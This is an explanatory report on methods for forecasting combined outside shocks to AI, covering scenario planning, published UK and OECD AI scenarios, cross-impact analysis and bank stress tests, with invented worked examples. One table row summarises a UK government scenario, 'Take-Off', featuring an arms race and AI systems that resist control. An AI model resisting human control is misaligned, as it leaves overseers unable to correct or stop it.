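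The next task is to separate what is already settled from what is uncertain. Wack's example of a settled event is heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin. Anyone who knows about the rain can say roughly when the flood will reach the cities downstream. For the data center, the number of chip factories that can be running in 2029 is largely settled, because new ones take years to build, but it is uncertain whether ships will be able to carry their chips.

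The planner then picks the two or three uncertainties that matter most and treats each as an axis with two ends. Each combination of ends becomes the basis of a story, which has to explain how the world got there. Writing the story helps check whether the combination is consistent. For example, a scenario with a long blockade of Taiwan and cheap new AI chips everywhere would have to explain where the chips came from.

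Finally, the planner names early signs that one story is coming true. For a blockade, these might include a jump in the cost of insuring ships near Taiwan, or chip designers paying extra to move orders to Arizona. A government that agreed on the signs in advance would find it harder to dismiss them.

### What a two-by-two grid hides

A planner who puts AI progress on one axis and world stability on the other gets four scenarios. Every future fits into one of them, but each scenario covers very different futures. The 2026 war on Iran and a blockade of Taiwan would both fall under fast progress in an unstable world. Chips kept arriving during the war, but a blockade would cut off most of the supply.

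Adding a third axis, for whether countries can trade chips freely, separates them. The table shows the eight cases for the invented data center.

| AI progress | World | Chip trade | What happens to the data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Stable | Open | Opens on time and fills up quickly |
| Fast | Stable | Restricted | Chips are late because of export controls, while demand climbs |
| Fast | Unstable | Open | Power and loans cost more, but the chips arrive |
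| Fast | Unstable | Restricted | A blockade stops new chips, while demand climbs |
| Slow | Stable | Open | Opens on time but stands partly empty |
| Slow | Stable | Restricted | Chips are late, but few users are waiting |
| Slow | Unstable | Open | Costs more to run and stands partly empty |
| Slow | Unstable | Restricted | New chips never arrive, and older ones are nearly enough |

Buying a reserve of chips early would help whenever AI progress is fast and trade is restricted, whether or not the world is stable. A planner using the four-box grid would probably treat the reserve as insurance against war and miss that it also protects against a trade dispute in peacetime. Kahn's two futures of 1967 had the same weakness, because they always paired free trade with harmony and protectionism with tension.

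Each added axis doubles the number of scenarios, so three axes give 8, five give 32 and six give 64. Managers can't use that many, and Wack came to think that even the six scenarios of 1972 were far too many. One solution is to check every combination but write stories for only a few. The other cases can still matter, so the planner should record why each was dropped.

### Do scenarios improve judgment?

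By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenario planning. But Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on how it affects judgment, all with students. Another study found that companies using scenarios grew faster and made higher profits, but successful companies may be more likely to adopt the method.

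Two of the three experiments measured confidence, and they reached opposite results. In Schoemaker's 1993 paper, *Multiple Scenario Development*, business students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin and gave a range around each forecast. They widened their ranges after using scenarios. Supporters of the method would hope for this, because people's ranges are usually too narrow. But the study had no control group. A 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek did have a control group. In it, psychology students forecast matters such as world population 50 years ahead, and those who read scenarios became more confident. The business students knew more about their subject, which might also explain the difference.

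Phadnis and colleagues instead ran workshops in which working experts, including shippers and officials, judged real proposals for American transport projects over the next 30 years. The experts gave their views before the workshop, after studying one scenario, and after discussing all the scenarios.

| | State transport department | Ocean port |
|---|---|---|
| Projects judged | 16 | 15 |
| Pairs of before-and-after judgments | 343 | 285 |
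| Share of judgments that changed | 55% | 69% |
| Overall confidence | No significant change | 0.811 before, 0.814 after |

The scenarios changed many individual opinions without making the experts more or less confident overall. The experts also came to prefer more flexible ways of making an investment. There was again no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had some of the same effects.

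After studying one scenario, experts became more favorable to projects that did well in it and less favorable to projects that did badly, even though the researchers had assigned the scenarios at random. The scenario an expert received was therefore no evidence of which future was more likely. An official who reads only a scenario about a war over Taiwan may likewise worry too much about chips, and one who reads only a scenario about fast growth may worry too little.

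According to Schoemaker, scenarios use one bias to offset another. People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable (the conjunction fallacy). A vivid story about an unlikely event can therefore lead someone who had ignored the event to take it seriously, but it can also make them overestimate its probability. If a forecaster judges four mutually exclusive scenarios one at a time and gives them 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%, each figure may look reasonable, but they add up to 130%. Dividing each by 1.3 brings the total to 100%, but the results are only right if the forecaster overestimated all four in the same proportion.

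### Outside crises in published AI scenarios

Governments have begun to use the method for AI. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five scenarios for testing policies. The office made its original set in 2023 by combining the extremes of five uncertainties, such as AI's capability and how far countries cooperate, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those that did not make sense, and experts voted for five of the remaining 13. The June 2026 update has six uncertainties and new stories.

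| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Main crisis in the story | Does it start outside AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | AI companies' shares fall in 2028 and credit shrinks | No |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Conflict in East Asia limits compute, and markets fall in 2028 | Partly |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Dangerous AI incidents | No |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI pushes unemployment to recession levels | No |
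| Take-Off | Accelerates | An arms race, and AI systems that resist control | No |

Open Frontier is the only one of the five scenarios with a clear outside shock, and it is a good example of shocks that arrive together because they are linked. Export controls and conflict in East Asia reduce the supply of compute. Businesses then turn to cheaper AI models that need less of it, the leading developers lose value, and the wider market falls. However, the office says cyberattacks by states are driving escalation, so some of the conflict may come from AI itself.

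Open Frontier has no figures for how much compute the conflict removes or how much it costs the economy. In the scenario, markets have stabilized by 2030 and AI is adding modestly to growth. That would be hard to reconcile with the losses Bloomberg Economics expects from a war over Taiwan, so it makes more sense to read the conflict as a smaller one.

This scenario, the UK government's only one with a disrupted chip supply, describes weaker AI in 2030 than already exists. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI systems in 2030 are still limited at producing new insights. In September 2026, three months after the office published the scenarios, AI solved an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. A department that wants to study very capable AI coinciding with a chip cut-off, the fourth case in the earlier table, will have to write its own scenario. Transformation Economy is the closest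 because it has the lowest score for cooperation, a measure that the office defines to cover conflict and disrupted AI supply chains, but the supply of compute has grown in that scenario.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has taken a narrower approach. Its paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Eight variants, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI", change what AI can do rather than the world around it. A war could be the reason that progress slows, but a reader can't tell from the four summaries whether it is. The reason matters to a government because a war would also damage trade and public finances, which the limits of current AI methods would not.

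The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that has written its own AI scenarios, comes closer to treating shocks separately. It says it took a template from RAND for stress-testing paths of AI progress against "plausible external shocks". A user can then apply the same shock to slow and fast progress and compare the results, which neither government set of scenarios makes easy.

### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

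Neither the Government Office for Science nor the OECD says how likely its scenarios are. Hobbs and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty about AI, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict its progress. The Government Office for Science argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. Another, practical argument is based on Wack's experience at Shell, where managers were attached to the future they already expected. A table of percentages would have given them a reason to plan for the most likely scenario and ignore the rest.

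Probabilities are useful because decisions often depend on them. Suppose that an unstable world and restricted trade each have a 20% chance, and that an emergency reserve costs $5 million and would save $50 million, but only if both happen. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 4%, the expected saving is $2 million, and the reserve isn't worth buying. Now suppose that trade is restricted in 60% of unstable futures and 10% of stable ones. The overall chance of restricted trade is still 20%, but the chance of both is 12%, the expected saving is $6 million, and the reserve is worth buying. Scenarios without probabilities would show only that the reserve helps in one of the four combinations, which is true in both cases and so can't settle whether to buy it.

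Planners who reject probabilities also tend to use them informally. Wack regarded the disruption scenarios as the most likely and called others miracles. The Government Office for Science says it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI up to 2030. In Open Frontier, its only scenario with an East Asian conflict, many companies and countries compete at that level. Readers can infer that the office thinks such broad competition is unlikely, but not how unlikely.

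Probabilities would also let people learn from mistakes. Using information up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not rule out AI abilities reaching a plateau at roughly their level at the time. The results Todd collected show that AI had moved far beyond that level within a year. If the paper had given the plateau a 5% chance, this would be unsurprising, but if it had given 40%, the forecasters would need to explain why they thought a plateau was so likely.

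The planner doesn't need a precise probability for a combined crisis. In the example, the reserve is worth buying if the chance of both events exceeds 5 divided by 50, or 10%. Experts can argue about whether the chance is above or below 10%, which is easier than agreeing on a figure. The strongest objection is that nobody can tell a 4% chance from a 12% chance, and this may well be true. In that case, the government still knows that its decision depends on the link between instability and trade, and can look for evidence about that link instead of writing more scenarios.

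## How does cross-impact analysis work?

In the last example, whether to buy the emergency reserve depended on a single link between an unstable world and restricted trade. A plan that covers ten events has 90 such links, because each event could change the chance of each of the other nine. Cross-impact analysis is a method for collecting experts' judgments about these links, checking whether the judgments can all be true together, and working out what they jointly imply. Its main tool is the cross-impact matrix, a table of how each event changes the probability of every other event.

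### From a game to a computer program

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed the method in 1966. Gordon recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* (1994) that they wanted to know whether people could base forecasts on their views of how future events might interact. The first version was a card game called Future, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotion. Each card gave an event and its probability, and a player rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, the player turned the card over and read how it changed the chances of other events. The events that had happened by the end of the game made up a scenario. Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely, and sometimes did best by investing in a different event that would raise the chances of the one they wanted.

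In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, wrote a computer program that played almost the same game many times and counted how often each event occurred. Gordon's 1994 account describes a later form of the procedure:

1. The analyst chooses the events, usually between 10 and 40. An event left off the list can't influence the results.
2. Experts estimate the probability that each event will occur by some date.
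3. For every pair, the experts estimate the new probability of one event if the other occurs.
4. The computer picks an event at random and uses a random number to decide whether it occurs.
5. The computer adjusts the chances of the remaining events, then picks another, until it has decided them all. This is one play.
6. The computer repeats the whole process, often thousands of times. The share of plays in which an event occurs is its final probability.

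In step 5 the computer works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% probability is odds of 0.25. If another event's effect is a factor of 6, multiplying the probability by 6 would give an impossible 120%, but multiplying the odds by 6 gives 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. An event that doesn't happen also changes the odds of the others.

### An impossible answer

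Suppose an expert estimates a 10% chance of a disruption to Taiwan's chip supply next year and a 20% chance of a financial crisis. The expert adds that a crisis is 70% likely if the disruption happens, and that the disruption is 60% likely if there is a crisis. These numbers are invented, and each looks reasonable on its own.

The last one is impossible. In 1,000 imagined years there are 100 with a disruption and 200 with a crisis. If 60% of the crisis years also had a disruption, there would be 120 years with both, but only 100 years have a disruption at all. The chance of a disruption given a crisis therefore can't exceed 100 divided by 200, or 50%. Gordon gives the general rule for any two events A and B:

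(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(B) ≤ P(A given B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

The lower limit matters when both events are likely. In Gordon's example, one event has a 50% chance and the other 60%, so both must happen in at least 10 of 100 futures. The chance of the first given the second must be between 17% and 83%.

In the Taiwan example, the expert's other answer narrows the range to a single number. If 70% of the 100 disruption years have a crisis, then 70 years have both, which is 35% of the 200 crisis years. With the answer corrected to 35%, the expert's judgments give a complete table of joint probabilities.

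| | Financial crisis | No financial crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's chip supply disrupted | 7% | 3% | 10% |
| No disruption | 13% | 77% | 90% |
| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

If a crisis and a disruption were independent, the chance of both would be only 2%. A crisis raises the odds of a disruption from 0.11 to 0.54, so the computer would multiply those odds by about 4.8 whenever it drew a crisis first.

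The expert could also keep both conditional answers and change a starting probability instead.

| Repair | Disruption | Crisis | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the chance of a disruption given a crisis to 35% | 10% | 20% | 7% |
| Raise the overall chance of a disruption | 17% | 20% | 12% |
| Lower the overall chance of a crisis | 10% | 12% | 7% |

Arithmetic alone can't determine how the estimates should be corrected, so Gordon leaves that decision to the experts. He considers what they learn from making it one of the method's main benefits. For example, an expert who feels sure about the 60% may realize that 10% was too low for Taiwan.

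Once the answers agree, two events don't need a simulation, because the chance that both occur can be calculated directly. It is 10% × 70% if the disruption is drawn first and 20% × 35% if the crisis is, and both equal 7%. With the uncorrected answers, both events would occur in 12% of the plays that started with the crisis and 7% of the others. The average would be 9.5% if each event were drawn first equally often, and would change if they weren't. The simulation becomes useful with ten events, which can combine in 1,024 ways.

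### What the starting probabilities mean

Experts can interpret a starting probability in two ways. The 10% for Taiwan may be the overall chance of a disruption, allowing for the possibility of a financial crisis. Or it may be the chance if no crisis occurs, and the analysis is then meant to add the effect of a crisis. Gordon says analysts have used both interpretations, and calls the first more elegant. The limits above apply only to the first interpretation.

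The choice of interpretation can matter more than any of the expert's individual answers. Under the second interpretation, the same 10%, 20% and 70% fit only one joint table, in which both events happen in 16% of years, compared with 7% under the first. The overall chance is then 23% for a disruption and 31% for a crisis. If a questionnaire doesn't tell experts which probability to give, the answers will probably be a mix of both kinds.

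### Causes and clues

The limits rule out only some contradictions, as Gordon's illustration shows. It covers five developments in the chemical industry and has 20 conditional probabilities, all within the limits. But the two conditional probabilities for each pair of developments should also imply the same joint probability, and in eight of the ten pairs they don't. In the other two pairs, neither development affects the other.

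One pair of events in the illustration is a decline in the returns on conventional research, with a 20% chance, and a shift of much chemical research to computers, with a 25% chance. The shift lowers the chance of declining returns to 5%, which implies a 1.25% chance that both happen. Declining returns raise the chance of the shift to 50%, which implies a 10% chance that both happen. Both estimates make sense as statements about causes, since poor returns would push companies toward computers, and computers would then improve returns. But they can't both be conditional probabilities, because if learning that the first event happened makes the second less likely, learning that the second happened must make the first less likely too.

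The question "what is the chance of B if A occurs?" can lead experts to confuse causes with evidence, because they can answer it by considering either what A would cause or what A would reveal. A financial crisis is some evidence of a blockade of Taiwan, even if no crisis has ever caused a blockade. Writers on the method disagree about whether it measures causes or correlations. Gordon says it draws attention to chains of causes. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques that AI companies could borrow from other industries, says the method establishes correlations and recommends a different technique for causes.

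The random drawing order also distorts the results. When Gordon makes the shift to computers certain and reruns the program, the chance of declining returns falls only from 20% to 13%, although the matrix gives 5%. This is probably because the program draws the returns first in about half of the plays, before the shift can affect them. The average of 20% and 5% is 12.5%, and the same averaging matches every other result in Gordon's two tests to within a percentage point. An analyst who made the Taiwan disruption certain in this way would get a 45% chance of a financial crisis instead of 70%. The analyst could avoid this by leaving the probabilities unchanged and counting only the plays in which the disruption happened.

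The program could mislead a government more seriously if the government used it to choose policies. Suppose disruptions in Taiwan cause financial crises, but crises have no effect on Taiwan. If the analyst sets the chance of a crisis to zero, to represent a perfect banking policy, the program lowers the chance of a disruption from 10% to about 7%. It treats the absence of a crisis as evidence that a disruption is less likely, even when the policy is what prevented the crisis.

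### Later versions

Most later versions change what experts have to supply or what the computer does with it. Murray Turoff proposed one in 1972 for events that happen only once and so have no statistical history. A participant first estimates the probability of every event, then revises the estimates after supposing that one event is certain to happen, or certain not to. The size of each revision gives the strength of the link between that event and another. *Major Extension to Cross-Impact Analysis* (Turoff and Bañuls, 2011) added separate categories for the conditions at the start of an emergency and for its outcomes, to make the method more useful in disaster planning.

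Turoff's version builds a scenario from every event with a probability of at least 50%. In the Taiwan example, the starting scenario has neither event. If the disruption becomes certain, the probability of the crisis rises to 70% and the crisis joins the scenario. If the crisis becomes certain, the probability of the disruption rises only to 35%, so the disruption stays out. This is a quick way to find chains of events, but it is poorly suited to rare shocks. Nearly all of them have probabilities below 50%, so the starting scenario is the same as the baseline forecast.

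Norman Dalkey, also in 1972, put conditional probabilities directly into the matrix, which lets an analyst check them against the rules of probability. With three or more events, checking each pair is not enough. Suppose an expert gives a chip shortage, a power shortage and a credit squeeze a 50% chance each, and says that no two of them ever happen together. Each pair passes the test, but the three probabilities add up to 150%, which is impossible for events that never overlap. Jackson and Lawton's *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis* (1976) sets out the requirements that a full set of probabilities must meet and expresses misgivings about how analysts were using the method. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the chance that several events all happen, which could replace the random simulation.

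In SMIC, a French method that Duperrin and Godet introduced in 1974, experts estimate the probability of each event both if another event happens and if it doesn't. A computer then looks for a set of scenario probabilities that obeys the rules of probability and is as close as possible to the experts' answers. This saves the experts from resolving every contradiction, but the automatic correction can produce numbers that nobody believes. In the Taiwan example, averaging the 7% and 12% would put the chance of both events at 9.5%, which implies a 95% chance of a financial crisis after a disruption, compared with the expert's estimate of 70%.

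Government bodies began using these methods in the 1970s. According to Gordon, the Paris Airport Authority commissioned a SMIC study of events that could affect its traffic up to 1990, and the US Central Intelligence Agency used cross-impact analysis to study the future of Rhodesia.

### Cross-impact balances

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, avoided probabilities in his version, cross-impact balance analysis. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) cites an early description of it from a 2001 project on the future of a liberalized electricity market, and the standard account appeared in 2006. The analyst lists factors instead of events and gives each a few possible states, such as "calm" and "crisis" for finance. Experts then score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another.

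The scores below are invented and run from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). Nothing in the table affects the chip trade, so it is an outside shock.

| | Finance: calm | Finance: crisis | Compute growth: fast | Compute growth: slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip trade: open | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Chip trade: disrupted | −2 | +2 | −3 | +3 |
| Finance: calm | | | +1 | −1 |
| Finance: crisis | | | −3 | +3 |
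| Compute growth: fast | +2 | −2 | | |
| Compute growth: slow | −2 | +2 | | |

A scenario picks one state for every factor. To test it, the analyst adds up the scores that each state receives from the other states in the scenario. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) defines a scenario as consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total, with ties allowed. For example, a scenario might combine open trade, calm finance and fast compute growth. Calm finance gets +1 from open trade and +2 from fast growth, a total of 3, while a crisis gets −3. Fast growth also gets 3 and slow growth gets −3, so the scenario is consistent.

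Of the eight possible scenarios, three pass:

- Trade is open, finance is calm and compute grows fast.
- Trade is open, finance is in crisis and compute grows slowly.
- Trade is disrupted, finance is in crisis and compute grows slowly.

The second is surprising. With open trade, the financial crisis and slow growth prolong each other, and together they outweigh the benefit of trade.

The analyst can also start from an inconsistent scenario and move every factor to its highest-scoring state, repeating until nothing changes. Suppose a trade disruption strikes a world with calm finance and fast compute growth. In the first round, compute growth becomes slow, while finance stays calm because its states tie at zero. In the second round, slow growth pushes finance into crisis. If trade then reopens, the crisis and slow growth persist because they are also consistent with open trade, so the temporary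 shock does permanent damage. Sometimes the process never settles. Starting from open trade, calm finance and slow growth, both finance and compute growth switch states, then both switch back, and the cycle repeats forever.

Recent work deals with temporary shocks in more detail. The model in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) follows a sequence of scenarios over several periods, can use a different matrix after conditions change, and draws many versions of the matrix at random to allow for uncertain scores. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) also addresses the method's lack of a time dimension.

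The Cascade Institute uses cross-impact balances in its Polycrisis Core Model. Each global system is a factor, and the institute looks for combinations of states in which the world could settle. The institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* says the scores can come from published research, experts or the analysts' own experience.

The main limitation for forecasters is that a consistent scenario isn't necessarily likely. The table above has two consistent scenarios with open trade, but it doesn't show whether the slump is about as likely as the boom or a hundred times less likely. The government deciding whether to buy the emergency reserve needed to know if the chance of both events happening was above 10%, and balances don't provide that probability.

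### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events it directly affects. Experts give a probability for each event under every combination of its direct causes. For the Taiwan example, the network has one arrow, from the disruption to the crisis, and needs three numbers: a 10% chance of a disruption, a 70% chance of a crisis if there is a disruption, and a 14.4% chance of a crisis if there isn't. These give the same joint table as before. The analyst calculates the chance of a disruption given a crisis, 35%, from these numbers instead of asking the expert, who therefore can't contradict them by answering 60%.

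The arrows also let the analyst separate causes from clues. To represent the perfect banking policy, the analyst removes the arrow into the financial crisis and sets the chance of a crisis to zero. The chance of a disruption correctly stays at 10%. If the government instead observes that no crisis has happened, the chance of a disruption falls to 3.75%. This works only if the experts have drawn the arrows in the right direction.

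The table compares what the methods require for ten events that either happen or don't. For cross-impact balances, it assumes that scoring one state of an event gives the other state the opposite score.

| Method | Numbers from experts | Result | Two events that affect each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon's procedure | 100 | Probabilities | Allowed, but answers often conflict |
| SMIC | 190 | Probabilities, after automatic repair | Allowed, with the same risk of conflict |
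| Cross-impact balances | 180 | Consistent scenarios without probabilities | Allowed |
| Bayesian network, at most two direct causes per event | 35 or fewer | Probabilities | Only if the network has separate time steps |

The network needs few numbers because analysts assume that most links are indirect. If every event could directly affect all later ones, ten events would need 1,023 numbers. Feedback loops are a bigger problem when shocks coincide. Falling AI investment can weaken banks, and weak banks can cut AI investment, but a basic network can show only one of these effects. Analysts can show both by drawing a copy of each event for every quarter, but this requires many more numbers. A network is usually the better choice for a few shocks with known mechanisms, while cross-impact balances suit problems with many feedback loops and little basis for estimating probabilities.

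### Too many pairs, and too few triples

The number of judgments in a cross-impact matrix grows roughly with the square of the number of events. A full matrix has 90 conditional probabilities for ten events and 1,560 for 40, and Gordon suggests that experts may tire before they finish. In principle, half of these judgments are unnecessary, because the starting probabilities and the chance of B given A determine the chance of A given B. Ten events therefore need only 45 answers, and the other 45 can be used to check whether the experts' answers are consistent.

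Even a complete and coherent matrix leaves out effects that appear only when three or more events combine. In the calm-and-stressed world from the first section, each of three shocks has a 10% chance and each pair happens together in 2% of years. A matrix could record these figures exactly, but they fit any chance of all three shocks between 0% and 2%, and the true figure is 0.55%. Gordon's program would multiply the odds of the third shock by 2.25 for each of the first two. Once both had occurred, it would give the third a 36% chance, when the correct figure is 27.5%. Its estimate for all three would be 0.72%. This error is modest because a single hidden condition links all three shocks. It would be much larger for an outage at the data center described earlier, which has two power suppliers and loses power only if both fail.

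Asking about every triple of events would add 120 combinations for ten events and 9,880 for 40. Gordon acknowledges that three-way effects may be important but that collecting the judgments would take far more work. A Bayesian network can represent these effects because the table for an event with two causes already has a row for both causes occurring. An analyst can therefore ask about triples only where one event is known to depend on two others in combination.

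### Tests, and uses in AI

No published study appears to have compared cross-impact forecasts with what later happened. The method assumes that, in at least some applications, experts judge conditional probabilities better than overall ones. Gordon calls this assumption unproved. Researchers could now score some of the old studies, such as the Paris airport forecasts, which ran only to 1990. One study would prove little, but a few dozen might show whether the matrices improved on the experts' starting probabilities.

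The existing experiments don't test the method's accuracy. *Cross-impact analysis experimentation* examines how revising the starting probabilities changes the ranking of linked events, which tests how sensitive the method is. Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, reviewed the main versions and tried one on an imaginary crisis in South Asia, which has no outcome to check the estimates against. Schindler defines a crisis partly by surprise and by how little time leaders have to respond. This suggests a practical limit, because a government would have to fill in the matrix beforehand and might find that it had listed the wrong events.

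Cross-impact analysis has had little use in AI forecasting. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* suggests that a company could list the events that contribute to a risk, ask experts how likely each is alone and given each of the others, and map the strongest links. It also warns that the technique is very complex. No AI company appears to have published such a matrix. The *AI-Simulated Expert Panels* study instead uses AI to simulate the panels that supply the scores for cross-impact balances covering 2025 to 2050. This removes the tedium of filling in a matrix of 40 events, but simulated panels face the same ambiguity as human ones about whether one event causes another or is only a clue to it.

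Someone forecasting the effects of AI could start with only four outside shocks, one for each route by which shocks reach AI companies. The forecaster would estimate a starting probability for each shock and a joint probability for each of the six pairs. That makes ten numbers, few enough to give a reason for each. The chance that all four shocks happen in the same year would need its own argument, because those ten numbers don't determine it.

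## What can macro stress tests teach AI forecasters?

A cross-impact matrix shows how likely shocks are to occur together, but not how much damage they would do. To estimate damage, bank supervisors run macro stress tests, in which they describe one severe combination of events, such as a deep recession and a fall in house prices, and calculate how banks or a whole economy would fare. Some of the banks they tested later went through a real crisis, so the method has a track record, which cross-impact analysis lacks.

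### How a stress test works

A hypothetical bank has $1,000 billion of assets and $80 billion of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything.

| Step | What supervisors do | Invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Describe a severe course of events | Over two years, unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall 25% |
| Losses | Use models of past defaults to predict unpaid loans | $45 billion |
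| Capital | Subtract the losses and add the bank's other earnings | 80 − 45 + 15 = $50 billion, or 5% of assets |
| Pass mark | Compare the result with a minimum | The minimum is 6%, so the bank is $10 billion short |

The bank would then have to raise $10 billion from investors. If they refused, it could get back to 6% by selling assets and using the money to repay debts. At full price it would have to sell $167 billion of assets. But a bank in trouble usually has to sell quickly and at a discount, and every sale at a loss reduces its capital further. At prices 2% below full value it would have to sell $250 billion, and at 3% below, $333 billion.

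These sales would push down the price of similar assets at other banks, which might then fall below the minimum and have to sell too. Supervisors call these losses second-round effects. They are hard to model because they depend on how banks react to each other. A test that leaves them out will make a crisis look milder than it is.

### The US test of 2009

In early 2009, investors could not tell which large American banks were solvent. Supervisors spent about ten weeks testing the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the industry's domestic assets, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which monitored the bank rescue. Four days after the results came out, Bernanke (2009) said in a speech, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, that the aim was to make sure these banks could absorb losses even if the economy did worse than expected.

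The supervisors' "more adverse" scenario also included falls in house prices of 22% in 2009 and 7% in 2010. The table compares the rest of the scenario with what happened.

| | Scenario for 2009 | Actual 2009 | Scenario for 2010 | Actual 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | −3.3% | −2.6% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Average unemployment | 8.9% | 9.3% | 10.3% | 9.6% |

According to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program: Overview of Results* (2009), the 19 banks would lose $600 billion over the two years in this scenario, including $455 billion on loans. The loan losses equaled 9.1% of their loans, a higher rate than in the Great Depression. At the end of 2008, the banks were $185 billion short of the capital supervisors wanted. They had since covered $110 billion of that through asset sales, other deals and good earnings in early 2009. Ten banks had to raise the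 remaining $75 billion, including $34 billion for Bank of America.

Nine of the ten banks that needed more capital had raised it by November. Investors had reason to believe the results, because supervisors published them bank by bank and the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that could not raise its own. The Treasury's promise makes it hard to say how much the test itself achieved. Without that promise, the test might have started a run on the ten weakest banks.

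The scenario was also not especially severe. Unemployment in 2009 was worse than supervisors had assumed. The Congressional Oversight Panel had warned in June that this was likely and recommended repeating the test if conditions worsened. The banks got through partly because conditions in 2010 were much better than in the scenario.

### Tests that failed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy or guarantee a large share of American mortgages, had been taking a stress test every quarter since 2002. They still met its requirements in March 2008. Six months later the government took control of both and eventually put in about $190 billion.

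*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, examined the part of the test that predicted defaults on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and found two main problems. The supervisor never updated the model while the rule was in force, even though the mortgage market was changing, and its house-price scenario was too mild. Either problem alone would have made the predicted losses too low.

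European supervisors had similar trouble. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks and failed seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by November their losses had helped push the Irish government to ask for an international bailout. The next year Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, passed with capital of 10.4% against a minimum of 5%. Governments had to break it up that October, less than three months later.

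In *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, Acharya, Engle and Pierret point to lenient capital requirements, rather than mild scenarios, as the weakness of the European tests. They compared the American and European tests with a simple estimate from share prices and other market data, and the two methods predicted similar losses. But supervisors required much less capital to cover those losses, because they let banks count assets they regarded as safe at a fraction of their value. Government bonds from euro area countries generally counted as zero, so a bank like Dexia could hold a great many of them and still report a high capital ratio. A supervisor can therefore predict losses well and still pass a weak bank if it requires too little capital.

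Alfaro and Drehmann (2009), in *Macro stress tests and crises*, say that few, if any, of the macro stress tests run before the 2008 crisis uncovered serious weaknesses. They also compared simple stress tests with a large sample of earlier banking crises. Unless the economy was already weak, nearly all the scenarios drawn from past data were milder than the real crisis. Stress tests usually assume that a recession comes before bank losses, but many of the crises did not begin with a fall in output.

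*Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012) concludes that these tests are poorly suited to giving early warning in calm times but can work well once a crisis has begun. In a boom, share prices are high, defaults are rare and borrowing is cheap, so banks look strongest just when they have taken on the most risk. In a crisis, everyone can see roughly which scenario to test, and a government may be ready to act on the results. Past tests fit this pattern, since the test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ran through a housing boom and the successful US test came after the crash. But the European tests also took place in a crisis, so good timing is not enough to make a test succeed.

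An argument about macro stress tests also applies to AI. The large technology companies' rising spending plans in 2026 are weak evidence that the AI industry could survive a crash, because we would also expect spending to rise shortly before one.

### How to choose a combination that is severe but plausible

*A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection* (Mokinski, 2017) defines a scenario as severe if it would do a lot of harm and plausible if its probability is more than negligible. Supervisors have often chosen scenarios by judgment or by copying the last crisis. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandacka and colleagues, 2009) proposed a systematic method in which the analyst decides how implausible a scenario may be, then searches everything within that limit for the most harmful combination.

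Their measure of plausibility is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives the distance of a scenario from the average outcome after allowing for how the shocks usually move together. Suppose two shocks are a and b standard deviations from their averages (a standard deviation is the typical size of a swing) and have a correlation of r. Then:

distance² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

The table applies the formula to two shocks of two standard deviations each. The last column gives the chance of a year at least that far from the average in any direction, including good ones, if both shocks follow the bell curve.

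| Correlation | Distance | Chance of a year at least this unusual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 1 in 14 |
| 0 | 2.83 | 1 in 55 |
| −0.5 | 4.00 | 1 in 3,000 |

The same pair of shocks can be fairly ordinary or extremely unlikely, depending on how they are correlated. Suppose the shocks are a jump in oil prices and a fall in AI share prices. If oil usually becomes expensive because a war has cut supply, shares probably fall at the same time, so the two shocks are positively correlated. If oil usually becomes expensive because the world economy is booming, shares probably rise, so the correlation is negative. A forecaster who estimated the correlation from boom years would therefore dismiss the combination, even if the next jump in oil prices came from a war.

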